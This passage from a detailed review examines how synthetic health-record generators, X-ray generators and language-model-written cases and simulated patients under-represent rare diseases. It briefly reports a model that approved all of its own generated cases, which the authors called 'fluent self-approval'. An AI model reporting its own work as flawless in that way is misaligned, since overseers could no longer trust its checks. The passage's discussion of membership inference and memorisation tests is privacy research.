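The benchmark covers only diagnosis codes, so it says nothing about how well generators reproduce blood counts, drugs or doctors' notes.

### How much of the gap is sample size

Part of the gap comes from setting about 10,000 synthetic patients against 45,517 real ones. If k real patients have a code, the chance that a perfect generator produces it at least once among 10,000 patients is about:

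1 − e^(−10,000k ÷ 45,517)

That gives 20% for a code with one patient, 67% for five, 89% for ten and 99% for twenty. Sample size can therefore explain many of the missing codes that only a few patients had, but hardly any of those that twenty or more had.

Sample size cannot explain the differences between generators, because all the samples were about the same size. PromptEHR produced fewer than half as many distinct codes as HALO, even though it averaged more codes per patient (11.7 compared with 9.7) and so had more chances to include a rare one.

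HALO missed 3,106 codes, and it is less clear how many of those a perfect generator would also have missed. The team could compare HALO's output with a random sample of real patients, as suggested earlier, and could also generate 45,517 patients with HALO. Even at that size, a perfect generator would miss about 37% of the codes that only one real patient had.

### Output settings that remove rare codes

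A trained model outputs probabilities, which the program converts into codes using a rule. Several of the rules in the benchmark make rare codes less likely to be generated, whatever the model has learned.

MedGAN and CorGAN include a code in a synthetic record when the model's value for that code reaches 0.5. Suppose 1,000 synthetic patients have belly pain and a history of swelling, and a model gives each of them a 10% chance of hereditary angioedema. Drawing at random with that probability would give the disease to about 100 of them, but a cut-off of 0.5 would give it to none. An adversarial network can still produce a rare code, but only if it raises the code's value to at least 0.5 for some patients, as MedGAN evidently did for many codes.

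At each step, the GPT-2 model keeps only the 50 most likely codes and discards nearly 7,000 others. A rare code can appear only if the patient's earlier codes make it one of those 50. The model also keeps only the most likely codes that together make up 95% of the probability, so if 2,000 rare codes share the last 5%, it removes all of them.

PromptEHR has the same 95% rule but no limit of 50 codes, because Jiang and colleagues wanted to keep rare codes available. However, they also added twice the logarithm of each code's real frequency to its score:

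new score = model's score + 2 × ln(frequency)

This multiplies the code's probability by its frequency squared. If one code is 1,000 times rarer than another, the rule makes it a million times less likely, on top of any difference the model has already learned. If the model had learned the frequencies correctly, the rarer code would be a billion times less likely than the other.

Rare codes could also enter PromptEHR's records through the first code of each visit, which the program drew from real frequencies for the patient's age and sex. With 12,913 visits, this step may account for many of the 1,772 codes. The original PromptEHR copied half of a real patient's codes into each synthetic record. Jiang and colleagues replaced that step so that the model would generate every code itself, so the low total describes their version better than the original.

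HALO draws each code at random according to its probability, with no cut-off, and had the best coverage. This fits the idea that output settings matter, but HALO also differs from the other generators in design and training. Generating new samples from the same trained models with the settings switched off would show how much each setting contributes, without retraining.

### Membership inference and copied patients

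A generator might also reproduce a rare patient by copying one. In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to tell whether a given person's record was in the source data. In the benchmark's version, the attacker measures how close each real record is to its nearest synthetic one and guesses that the closer half were in the source data. These guesses were 49% to 53% accurate for the five generators, compared with 50% for random guessing.

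Jiang and colleagues report that the attack succeeded more often on rare codes. As they widened the set of codes from 90% to 99% of the vocabulary, which they describe as adding rare codes, the attack's accuracy rose for nearly all the generators. They conclude that rare codes help to identify people.

The team's other results cast doubt on that reading. CorGAN's R² was about zero on all of these sets, including the 99% set, but 0.62 on the full vocabulary. Common codes dominate R², so leaving out the rarest 1% of codes could hardly change it. The missing 1% were therefore probably the most common codes. If so, the attack improved as common codes were added back to the records, and the result provides little evidence about rare ones.

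Rare patients could still be at risk even when an attack does no better than chance overall. Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal (2026), in *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs*, point out that such an attack can confidently identify a few distinctive patients. To test a way of detecting memorised records, they attached a random label, A or B, to the records of 1,000 patients and trained a transformer on them for far longer than usual. The model then gave almost full probability to the correct label for those patients, but did no better than chance on 28,560 others. Since the labels were random, the model could only have learned them by memorising them.

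Stibbe and colleagues caused the memorisation on purpose, so their result doesn't show how often it happens in normal training. But copying would compromise privacy, and it would also undermine a developer's test because copies of one patient are not independent cases.

### HIV in a larger set of records

In *CEHR-XGPT*, Pang, Park and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on records from about 2.6 million patients at Columbia University's medical centre in New York. Their model includes the number of days between visits in the sequence, which helps it reproduce the course of an illness. They generated 3.7 million usable synthetic patients and used HIV to test whether the model could reproduce an uncommon disease.

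The number of patients was about right. The team found 28,601 synthetic patients with HIV and 25,628 real ones, and gives their shares as 0.7% and 0.8%. (The synthetic count works out at 0.76%.)

Their treatment was less accurate, since all 15 of the most common HIV drugs were rarer among synthetic patients than real ones. The gap was small for the most common drug, emtricitabine, which 35.8% of synthetic patients and 39.5% of real ones had taken. But lopinavir and ritonavir were little more than half as common in the synthetic group, at 2.7% instead of 5.2% and 10.8% instead of 19.2%. Adding up the rates for all 15 drugs gives an average of 1.5 drugs per synthetic patient and 2.2 per real patient. HIV treatment usually combines several drugs, so a system that recognises HIV partly from prescriptions might miss more synthetic patients than real ones.

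The model was also somewhat inaccurate on long courses of treatment. Patients who had taken diabetes drugs continuously for three years made up 0.11% of the synthetic patients and 0.18% of the real ones. For depression, the synthetic figure was too high, at 0.18% compared with 0.14% in the real data.

Rare items tended to be too common in all kinds of record, the opposite of the pattern in the June 2026 benchmark. This may be because Pang and colleagues pooled patients generated under many output settings, some of which may have favoured unlikely items. If so, output settings can make rare items too common as well as too rare.

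HIV is a fairly easy test of whether a generator can reproduce rare conditions, because the real data contained more than 25,000 patients with it. If hereditary angioedema affects 1 in 50,000 people, about 52 of 2.6 million patients would have it, and many of them might not have a diagnosis.

### Adding medical knowledge to a diffusion model

For diseases with very few patients, a generator could combine patient data with written knowledge. Uppalapati, Abdulkareem and Yimenicioglu (2025), in *RareGraph-Synth*, built a network of about 8 million links between diseases, symptoms, drugs, laboratory tests and side effects from public databases. Their diffusion model uses the links to decide how much noise to add to each item in a record:

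β_v(t) = β(t) × (1 − λψ_v)

Here β(t) is the normal amount of noise, ψ_v measures how strongly item v is linked to the patient's disease, and λ sets how much this link reduces the noise. Closely linked items receive less noise, so the model is more likely to keep them with the disease.

The team tested the method on amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which destroys the nerves that control muscles. With λ set to 0.3, the distance between the synthetic and real distributions of codes was 0.031, compared with 0.052 for the same model without the links. A classifier trained on the synthetic records and tested on real ones lost 4.7 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 9.9 without the links.

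These results come from at most ten test patients per disease, because the team kept no more than 100 MIMIC-III patients for each and set aside a tenth of them for testing. With so few patients, a difference of five percentage points could easily be due to chance. The paper mentions a second disease, severe combined immunodeficiency, but its table of results covers only ALS.

The design could also make atypical patients rarer. Databases mostly record links that doctors already know, so the design adds the least noise to a disease's usual signs and the most to its unusual ones. This should help the generator reproduce a rare disease with its usual signs, but may make it worse at reproducing a common disease with unusual ones.

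For extreme laboratory values, Gu and colleagues describe a statistical approach that does not depend on known links. It models values above a high threshold μ with the generalised Pareto distribution:

P(X > x | X > μ) = (1 + ξ(x − μ) ÷ σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ and the shape ξ are estimated from the real values above the threshold. Suppose the threshold for platelet counts is 400, σ is 100 and ξ is 0.2. About 24% of the counts above 400 would then exceed 568, the Swiss patient's count, and 1.9% would exceed 1,000. If ξ were close to zero, only 0.25% would exceed 1,000. An adversarial network that uses this distribution can produce extreme values on request. The approach works for anything measured on a scale, but it can't add a missing symptom or an unusual combination of diagnoses.

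### Rare findings in synthetic X-rays

Image generators also have more trouble with rare findings. In *CheXGenBench*, Dutt, Sanchez and colleagues (2025) trained 11 models to produce chest X-rays from written descriptions, using 237,388 images from the same Boston hospital, and even the best models struggled with the less common findings. Dutt and colleagues calculate each measure separately for each finding because healthy X-rays, the largest group in the collection, dominate any overall average.

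*X-ray Insights Unleashed* (2025) points out that generators used to make up for a shortage of rare images learn from collections with the same shortage. According to *Causal Disentanglement for Robust Long-tail Medical Image Generation* (2025), this shortage makes generated images of rare findings less accurate and less varied.

*Clinically Aware Synthetic Image Generation for Concept Coverage in Chest X-ray Models* (2026) warns that synthetic X-rays can look different from one another without adding new combinations of findings. For example, testing a classifier on a thousand images of the same large pneumothorax in different ribcages would not reveal whether it misses small pneumothoraces.

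Generating images from a written description gives the developer more control over what appears in them. Stanford Medicine's *AI steps into the looking glass with synthetic data* describes RoentGen, a diffusion model trained on more than 200,000 chest X-rays. A user can ask for "moderate bilateral pleural effusion and mild pulmonary edema" (fluid around both lungs and some in them). A user can also ask for a rare finding, but the model still has to generate it based on its training examples. Akshay Chaudhari, one of RoentGen's developers, says that medical AI must still be evaluated on real data.

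### Editing real scans to test a classifier

Editing a real scan is often a better way to test a classifier than generating a new scan, because most of the image remains real. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) combines RoentGen with a program that modifies existing images. The user supplies a patient's X-ray and names a finding, and the program adds it and is designed to leave the rest of the anatomy unchanged.

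A radiologist and a trainee each rated 400 edited scans. They judged 93% realistic, but the study included no real scans for comparison, so they may have been too generous. For six of the eight conditions, 89% to 99% of the scans showed the requested finding. The rate was only 76% for emphysema and 70% for lung nodules, so the team dropped both.

Cooke and colleagues then took X-rays with no reported abnormality, made six versions of each, every one with a different finding added, and ran four existing classifiers on them. A good classifier should raise its score for the added finding and leave unrelated scores unchanged, but all four also changed their scores for other conditions. Ark+, the least affected, still raised its scores for the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points in the versions with an added lung mass. The researchers conclude that the classifiers use signs of general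 illness as a shortcut.

Some of those changes may have been correct, because the program often added more than the user requested. An unrequested enlarged heart appeared in 35% to 50% of edits for most conditions, and in 92% of edits for fluid in the lungs. A classifier was right to raise its score for an enlarged heart on those scans. The shift in hernia scores is harder to explain this way, since the raters seldom found that the program had added unrelated conditions.

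Extra findings would be a serious problem in a test for missed pneumothorax, which this study did not include. An editing program trained on images like ChestX-ray14's, where most pneumothorax patients have a chest drain, might add a drain along with the pneumothorax. The test would then fail to expose models that rely on the drain to detect pneumothorax. Someone would need to check each edited scan for added drains.

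The study also covered only common findings. Like any other generator, the editing program would have few examples of a rare finding to learn from.

### Training on generated data

Rare cases become even rarer when a generator learns from another generator's output. This effect is called model collapse, and the tail of the data disappears first. Shumailov and colleagues drew wide attention to it in 2024.

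Chance alone causes some of the loss. Suppose a set of records contains one patient with a certain diagnosis, and a perfect generator produces a new set of the same size. There is a 37% chance that the new set contains no patient with that diagnosis. If each new generator trains only on the previous set, a diagnosis that disappears can't return, and the chance that it has disappeared after four rounds is 69%. Real generators lose rare cases faster, because training and output settings also make those cases less likely to appear.

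In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 216,307 real radiology reports, had it write new ones, and trained a fresh copy of the original model only on those. After four rounds of training on synthetic reports, the vocabulary had shrunk from 12,078 words to about 200. Masses, nodules and fractures no longer appeared in the sample the team examined, while pneumonia and an enlarged heart remained.

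In a second experiment, the team trained a series of models to write reports on real chest X-rays, with each new model learning from reports written by the previous one. The share of reports that said "no acute findings" when the X-ray showed a dangerous condition rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. The exact size of this increase is uncertain because the paper's figures for pneumothorax contradict each other. In one part of the paper, the share of cases detected falls from 82% to 30%, but in another the final model reports a pneumothorax in 95% of all images.

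Synthetic X-rays also got worse over four rounds, with their distance from real ones (FID) rising from 22.9 to 115.9. Common findings such as an enlarged heart appeared about as often as before, but pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid) appeared less often. The share of male patients grew from 53% to 70%.

These experiments are more extreme than normal practice, since few developers would train a model only on synthetic data for four rounds. The first language model, GPT-2, is also very small by current standards. A larger model trained on eye-clinic notes kept its vocabulary but filled its notes with irrelevant words, and the terms that distinguish types of glaucoma became 78.5% less frequent.

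Keeping real records in each round should help, because a rare patient in those records is available to every new generator. In experiments by He and colleagues, more real data slowed the decline in both text and images. But with 25% real reports, the vocabulary still fell to 43 words, or 93 when the team also filtered out poor synthetic reports. Raising the number of synthetic reports from 10,000 to 25,000 did not prevent the loss either.

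Some hospital data may already be contaminated. In a survey cited by He and colleagues, 31.5% of US hospitals were using generative AI in their clinical work in 2024. A developer who wants a generator to learn rare presentations may therefore do better with older, human-written records, even if some of the treatments in them are out of date.

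## Cases and simulated patients written by language models

A language model can write a case of hereditary angioedema for a developer who has no records of the disease, because it has learned from textbooks, case reports and medical websites. A one-sentence prompt is enough, whereas Synthea needs a module. But a short prompt leaves most of the patient unspecified, and the model tends to fill in the most likely details.

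### From prompt to finished case

Developers can prompt a language model with the name of a disease, a source text such as an exam question or a real radiology report, or a profile that lists the history, symptoms and test results the case must contain. The model writes the case, and then a clinician or another model checks it.

*MeditronFO* (2026), which describes a way of building clinical language models, includes a typical prompt for generating questions. It instructs the model to act as an expert medical educator and, using five existing questions as a guide to format and difficulty, write a new one that "would be unconditionally approved by a medical review board". The prompt does not specify a disease or call for unusual signs. Its wording probably favours cases that no reviewer would query, so it is poorly suited to producing atypical ones.

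In *Almost Clinical* (2026), a professor of mental health nursing examined psychiatric records written by two language models. The patients' stories were mostly realistic and the terminology was right, but many details differed from clinical practice, including wording unlikely to appear in real records.

Having a model check the cases is cheaper but less independent. In *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026), the same model wrote each case and checked it against a set of rules. Qwen's cases all passed its own check at the first attempt. The team took this as a warning about "fluent self-approval" and added an external check.

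### Why the default case is typical

*The Average Patient* (2026) gives the clearest evidence that models write typical patients by default. It had 17 language models fill in psychiatric questionnaires as patients and compared their answers with those of real people who had the same total score. One questionnaire, the PHQ-9, covers nine symptoms of depression, each rated from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). Real people with the same total often have quite different symptoms. One may sleep badly and lose interest in things, while another feels worthless and cannot concentrate.

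The models gave nearly every simulated patient nearly every symptom. Among forms with total scores from 15 to 24, at least 99% of those completed by the models included all of the first eight symptoms, compared with 47% to 62% of those completed by real people. On a questionnaire about physical complaints, the models also often left out unusual symptoms. They reported fainting spells in 21% of cases, compared with 76% among real people with the same total scores.

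The paper explains this with a limit on how much a set of simulated answers can vary:

H(X) ≤ I(Π; X) + Σ H(Xₖ | Π)

H measures variation in bits, X is a patient's full set of answers, Xₖ is the answer to question k, and Π is the prompt. I(Π; X) measures how much the answers vary because the prompts differ. If every prompt is the same, that term is zero, and all the variation has to come from randomness in the separate answers. This randomness averaged only 0.29 to 0.73 bits per question for the models, compared with 1.15 to 1.51 for real people. Over nine questions, that allows the equivalent of 6 to 97 equally likely patients for the models and roughly 1,300 to 12,500 for real people.

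Imitation doesn't have to produce such uniform patients. In one of the datasets, researchers asked 39 uninjured students to fake an injury for money. They answered "not at all" 90% as often as injured students with the same totals. None of the models playing an injured student gave that answer more than 37% as often.

The same reasoning applies to any repeated prompt, not only to psychiatric questionnaires. Suppose a model asked for "a patient with a heart attack" includes chest discomfort 99% of the time. A thousand cases would then contain about 10 patients without it, compared with 190 at the German rate. A developer would need 5,900 cases to get 59 such patients.

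The developer can avoid this by choosing the presentation before calling the model. A program could draw "breathless, no chest pain" with a probability of 12% and put it in the prompt. The model was very likely trained on descriptions of such heart attacks, so it should be able to write one on request. The prompt then works like a branch in a Synthea module, and someone still has to know about the presentation to include it.

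### Stereotyped patients

Models also fill in a patient's sex and race when the prompt leaves them open. According to *Fairness in AI-Driven Oncology*, a 2024 study by Zack and colleagues found that GPT-4 overrepresented Black patients in its cases of prostate cancer, high blood pressure, HIV and sarcoidosis (an inflammatory disease), though its figures for colon cancer were close to the real ones. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a review that covers the same study, reports that GPT-4 also recommended advanced imaging less often for patients from under-represented racial groups.

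Later reasoning models also got the racial mix of patients wrong. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, published in May 2026, examined 36,000 cases of 18 conditions written by OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Black patients were over-represented by a median of 44 percentage points in o3-mini's cases and 31 in DeepSeek-R1's. The share of at least one racial group was wrong by more than 20 points for 14 of the 18 conditions with o3-mini and 16 with DeepSeek-R1.

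The wording of these cases varied widely, and fewer than 0.1% of pairs were near-duplicates, so a developer who checked only for repeated text would have found no problem.

In heart disease, the skew is towards men. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms* found that 901 of the 1,000 heart failure patients GPT-4 generated were male, compared with about half of real patients. GPT-4 over-represented men in 14 of 15 conditions, by an average of 30 percentage points. GPT-4o over-represented them in 11, by an average of 19 points, and over-represented women in the other four.

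A shortage of women would also make atypical heart attacks rarer in the set, because women are more likely to have no chest discomfort. If 25% of women and 15% of men had none, the overall rate would be 20% in an evenly split set and 16% in one that was 90% male. Setting each patient's sex and race in the prompt from published figures solves this problem, but it doesn't help with traits the developer never thought to set.

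### Synthetic radiology reports in the AI Airlock

In the AI Airlock, the manufacturer Philips guided the model with source texts instead of a bare prompt. The AI Airlock is a programme in which the UK's medicines and medical devices regulator, the MHRA, works with manufacturers on unsolved questions about AI. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) describes the study. Philips was developing AutoImpression, a language model that uses the findings in a radiology report to write the "impression", the short summary at the end. To test it, Philips wanted more reports with abnormal findings, from a wider range of patients.

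Philips took real reports from MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital, and had a language model write 4,000 synthetic ones. Each kept a real report's structure, type of scan and reason for the scan, but had new, randomised findings. This is a good way to get variety, but it may pair findings and reasons for a scan that seldom occur together in practice.

Philips compared the synthetic reports with the originals by using software to extract a diagnosis code for each condition mentioned as present. The code frequencies differed noticeably, and several codes appeared only in the synthetic reports. The MHRA considers this consistent with the aim of adding variety. It could be, but the comparison can't show whether the extra codes came from plausible rare findings, implausible ones or mistakes by the extraction software. A second program compared each synthetic report with its original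 for similarity in meaning. Most pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8, where 1 means identical.

Two US radiologists then rated 20 pairs of real and synthetic reports on scales from 1 to 5. One of them could not tell which reports were synthetic. The two radiologists' scores showed no significant correlation, except on how professional the language of the real reports was, where one tended to give low scores when the other gave high ones (a correlation of −0.52). The MHRA suggests that 20 pairs were too few or that the radiologists needed more training in using the scales.

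This disagreement also weakens the automated measures, because Philips used the radiologists' scores to calibrate them. The correlation between the program's similarity score and the radiologists' average rating of clinical similarity was 0.39, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.71. The MHRA concludes that the measure "effectively captured clinical differences", but these 20 pairs don't support a claim that strong.

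Philips also used a language model as a judge to score impressions from 0 to 10 for accuracy, clarity, completeness and groundedness (whether the impression follows from the findings). Two radiologists reviewed its scores for 70 impressions, giving 140 ratings of each measure. They rejected the judge's score 23 times for clarity, 31 for groundedness, 35 for accuracy and 49 (35% of ratings) for completeness, the measure that should reveal a missed finding.

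The judge tended to give high scores, often a 9. It also preferred impressions that recommended a next step, even when the radiologists thought that step, such as surgery, was inappropriate. The MHRA describes where 35 of the 70 impressions came from, and all 35 summarised real reports, so the disagreements are better evidence about the judge than about the synthetic data.

The study did not test rare findings. Philips did not count how many real diagnoses were missing from the synthetic reports or measure how often AutoImpression left out a rare finding. The two radiologists scored the reports in the 20 pairs for clinical soundness, but such a small sample could reveal little about rare findings. A finding that appears in 1% of reports would be absent from about 82% of samples of 20 reports. Philips also planted errors in 20 real and 20 synthetic reports, such as swapping left and right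 or deleting a finding. These could have shown how reliably the judge notices an omission, but Philips did not publish a detection rate.

### Synthetic Hospital

In *Synthetic Hospital*, Park, Chen and Dettmers (2026) constrained the language model much more. They built 1,268 patients from 5,602 questions in the style of US medical licensing exams, with each question becoming one hospital visit.

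Kimi 2.5, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, first extracted the diagnoses and findings from every question. A program matched these to standard medical codes and grouped the questions into patients. It added a question to a group only if the person described was compatible in age and sex with the others and the question shared a diagnosis with one already in the group. Kimi then wrote a background and a timeline to connect the visits. Most of the correct answers for the test come from the coded diagnoses, so they don't depend on the narrative Kimi wrote.

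The program combined three questions, about a 52-year-old man and two 58-year-old men, into one patient by linking them through type 2 diabetes and acute kidney injury. The combined patient is a 58-year-old who has a perforated appendix and septic shock, then a diabetic crisis eight months later, and respiratory failure eight months after that.

This method can produce unusual sequences of illness, but it is poorly suited to conditions that alter each other's signs. If it joined a question about vitamin B12 deficiency to one about polycythemia vera, each visit would keep the findings from its own question, so neither would show the Swiss patient's masked blood counts.

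Park and colleagues tested realism by showing ten doctors five synthetic records and five real ones, with the real records converted to the same format so that the layout would not reveal the source. The doctors identified the source correctly in 53 of 100 judgements, about what guessing would produce. This suggests that those five synthetic records were realistic, but the doctors did not see the other 1,263. If a fifth of all the synthetic records had an obvious flaw, a random sample of five would still have a 33% chance of including no flawed records.

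A doctor also listed 119 relationships between diagnoses that the system should contain, such as the one between diabetes and kidney disease. The system contained 111 of them, although doctors had added 15 of those by hand. Most of the eight missing pairs have no findings in common. One pair is dermatomyositis, a rare muscle and skin disease, and the hidden cancer that sometimes accompanies it. Doctors can easily miss a link between two conditions that look unrelated, so the missing pairs would have been useful test cases.

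Ten AI models took the test. In the main task, they read a patient's whole record and listed the diagnoses. The score combines precision P, the share of listed diagnoses that are correct, with recall R, the share of true diagnoses found:

score = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R)

On R, which counts a critical diagnosis three times as much as a routine one, Kimi 2.5 scored highest, at 0.73, though having written the records may have helped it. GPT 5.3 scored 0.70, Gemini 3.1 0.68 and Claude Opus 4.6 0.62. Seven doctors tested on 13 of the patients averaged 0.66, and the best scored 0.89. When the models had to summarise a record, the best, Opus 4.6, scored only 0.55 for including the key findings. Judging by version numbers, all the companies that make these models have since released much stronger ones, except Kimi's maker, Moonshot. The scores are therefore better evidence of the test's difficulty than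 of what AI can do now.

Park and colleagues also compared the mix of diagnoses with that of 11,481 patients from Synthea. The table shows each group's share of all diagnoses.

| Diagnosis group | Exam questions | Synthetic Hospital | Synthea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health status and contact with services | 2.9% | 9.3% | 56.8% |
| Hormones and metabolism | 10.1% | 13.8% | 3.1% |
| Circulation | 9.6% | 12.6% | 1.4% |
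| Tumours | 7.1% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Conditions present from birth | 3.9% | 1.9% | 0.1% |

More than half of Synthea's entries are not illnesses, so Synthetic Hospital offers far more diagnostic problems per patient. That makes it suitable for testing, but its disease frequencies can't be used to estimate those of a real population. Building the patients also halved the share of conditions present from birth and made hormonal and circulatory diseases more common. Adding long-term illnesses such as diabetes to patients' backgrounds may explain some of this change.

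Park and colleagues acknowledge that material written for education may under-represent rare or atypical presentations. *PsychiatryBench* (2025), a test built from psychiatry textbooks, reports almost the opposite problem, that textbooks often over-represent rare, complex or "classic" cases. Both can be true, because exam writers like rare diseases but usually include the signs needed to work out the answer. A test built from their questions may therefore cover rare diseases quite well and common diseases with unusual signs badly. Synthetic Hospital's published scores do not separate these two kinds of case.

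### A plan for uncommon cases in general practice

Songsiritat (2025), in *SynGP500*, starts from a list of conditions. Songsiritat, an Australian general practitioner, used GPT-5 to write 500 notes of the kind a GP makes during a consultation. The plan has three tiers:

- common conditions, such as high blood pressure;
- less common but important ones, such as Addison's disease (a failure of the adrenal glands);
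- rare ones, such as Takayasu's arteritis (an inflammation of the large arteries).

The first two tiers come from the training curriculum for Australian GPs. The third tier would come from specialist curricula and medical literature, but the 500 notes do not include it.

Working from a curriculum is a sensible way to stop a model from repeating the same few diseases. Songsiritat also varied the setting, the patient's circumstances and the doctor's writing style, and deliberately left in typing errors. One note describes a patient few bare prompts would produce, a tiler with a swollen knee and neglected diabetes who also needs housing forms filled in.

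Weighting the cases by real frequency works against the plan's other aim. Songsiritat matched the notes to a national study of why Australians see a GP, and most named categories came within one or two percentage points of the study's figures. But "other" reasons made up 40.4% of real visits and only 28.1% of the synthetic ones, which Songsiritat attributes to the emphasis on the curriculum. That category holds the reasons too infrequent to be listed separately, so rare reasons probably make up a smaller share of the synthetic notes than of real practice.

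Nobody has yet compared the notes with real ones, because that needs ethics approval. A language model screened them for serious errors, and Songsiritat, the only clinician involved, reviewed and corrected those it flagged. When software that recognises medical terms was trained on the notes, its score rose from 0.61 to 0.70 on 19 test notes, which Songsiritat had also invented. Nobody has tested whether the method can write convincing rare cases, or whether a diagnostic AI's errors on them would match its errors on real patients. The set is also too small for measuring miss rates, because at 59 cases per condition, 500 notes would cover only eight conditions.

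### How simulated patients get their history

A simulated patient is a language model that plays a patient in conversation with the system under test. This is a harder test than a written case because the system has to ask for the information it needs.

Developers give a simulated patient a case file and rules for using it. The rules in *MedEasy* (2026), a system for training medical students, are typical. The patient must avoid medical terms, use only facts in the file, and refuse to summarise its history in a doctor's language. When the file doesn't cover a question, the patient should reply with something like "No" or "I didn't really notice."

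That last rule stops the model from inventing symptoms, but in tests of rare disease it can turn a gap in the patient's file into evidence against the right diagnosis. Suppose the file describes a patient with hereditary angioedema but omits a parent's unexplained swelling. A good system asks about the family, is told "No", and moves towards appendicitis. The file therefore needs an answer to every question a specialist would ask.

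Some test builders use published case reports as a source of rare cases. *MTDiag* (2026) combines these reports with emergency department records and an earlier synthetic dataset that covers only 49 diseases. *TeleMedBench* (2026) takes the medical facts from a published case and the patient's behaviour from a similar real online consultation. It releases the information in stages, so neither the simulated patient nor the AI doctor has all of it at once.

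Simulated patients' statements usually match their files. In *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026), a model judge rated 96.6% of 8,210 medical statements accurate, 1.1% inaccurate and 2.3% unsupported by the file. Few statements were inaccurate or unsupported, but a single wrong answer about family history could change a diagnosis that depends on it.

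### Human users and simulated users

A simulated patient that sticks to the facts does not necessarily behave like a person. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated patients with human participants. The Oxford-led team recruited 1,298 people in the UK and gave each person one or two of ten written scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache. Participants had to imagine having the symptoms, choose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. The team randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any source they would normally use at home.

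The team then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o in place of the participants. They instructed it to play a patient without medical knowledge, use everyday language and not invent symptoms. GPT-4o held ten conversations per scenario with each of the three models, or 300 in all.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
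| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People using a chatbot were no better at choosing the level of care than the control group, and they were worse at naming a condition. The simulation reproduced about half of the loss in naming conditions and none of the loss in choosing care.

Simulated scores were also poor predictors of which scenarios people would find hard. The line relating simulated and human scores would have a slope of 1 if they rose together point for point. The slope was between 0.20 and 0.33 for the level of care, depending on the model, and about zero for naming conditions.

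Simulated patients were also too consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten conversations led to the right level of care or all ten led to the wrong one. A developer learns little more from ten conversations that end the same way than from one, so the 300 conversations are closer to 30 independent cases.

Transcripts of the human conversations show problems that the simulation missed. In 16 of the 30 conversations the team read, the person began with only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those they supplied more later. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but participants often left it out of their answers. Small differences in wording also affected the advice. Two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar messages, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency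 care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The participants were healthy volunteers, and someone with a real headache might describe it differently. The models date from 2024, and current ones may ask better questions. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that this lag is common. By mid-2026, the newest models named in medical studies were about 18 months old on average at publication. GPT-4o was also the only model used to simulate patients, so the results may not apply to better-designed simulated patients.

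Bean and colleagues chose common conditions and note that the results might differ for rare conditions or less typical presentations. The gap between real and simulated patients could well be larger there. A person with hereditary angioedema who is having an attack of belly pain may not think to mention a parent's history of swelling, while a simulated patient with that fact in its file may mention it unprompted.

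Research outside medicine supports this concern. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared simulated and human customers of AI customer-service agents. The agents succeeded with 63.6% of human customers and up to 77.8% of simulated ones. The simulated customers gave all the relevant information at the start and tolerated the agents' mistakes.

### Making simulated patients less helpful

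Developers have since tried to make simulated patients harder to interview. *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) changed an existing simulator, PatientSim, so that patients were vague about where a symptom was, what it felt like, when it began, how long it lasted, and what made it better or worse. Talkative patients could also hide these gaps with irrelevant details. Clinicians found the new version more realistic.

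*VeriSim* (2026) adds communication problems to simulated patients' answers. This lowered Qwen-2.5-72B's diagnostic accuracy from 84.5% to 69.2%, and that of the much smaller Mistral-7B from 58.0% to 33.5%. However, a harder simulated patient isn't necessarily more realistic, and simulated patients who are more confused than real patients would make a system look worse than it is.

Asking people whether a simulated patient seems real is not enough to test its realism. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and Huang (2026), in *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?*, found that participants identified simulated patients' replies less often than chance, even though the human replies had more emotional variation. *PSI-Bench* (2026) compares simulators of depressed patients with human patients' behaviour, and also found differences that earlier evaluations had overlooked.

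*The Average Patient* shows how too little variety among simulated patients can make a test less informative. Its researchers interviewed simulated patients with depression and had a model rate each symptom from the transcript. When the prompt gave only a severity, such as "moderate", almost every symptom was rated as present, so a rater that marked every symptom as present would have done as well as a careful one. When the simulated patients were instead given real survey respondents' answers as background, 18.8% of the symptoms were absent. The careful rater then matched the background on 96% to 98% of symptoms, while the rater that marked every symptom as present would have matched on 81%.

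Real answers restored half to two-thirds of the natural variation in the interviews, and other remedies did less. Questionnaires filled in from a one-line prompt had a median of 16% of the variation among real people. Adding a biography raised this to 23%, telling the model that people differ raised it to 29%, and showing it five real answer sheets raised it to 48%. Larger models did not reliably do better.

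A developer can therefore get more varied patients by taking the symptoms from real people and using the language model only for the wording. Case reports are the obvious source for rare presentations, but they include what doctors eventually found out, much of which real patients may never mention. The developer could measure these omissions with Bean and colleagues' method, without recruiting anyone who has the disease. Volunteers and a simulated patient would receive the same account of hereditary angioedema, and the developer would count how often each told the chatbot about the parent's swelling.

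## Privacy protection and its cost for rare cases

*Position* (2026), a paper on privacy claims for synthetic data, describes people with rare combinations of traits as both the hardest to model accurately and the easiest to re-identify. In a city of 500,000 people, roughly 10,000 might be women in their forties with high blood pressure. Only about ten people would have hereditary angioedema, and perhaps one of them would be a woman in her forties. A developer would want synthetic cases closely modelled on her, but anyone who knows her might recognise her in them.

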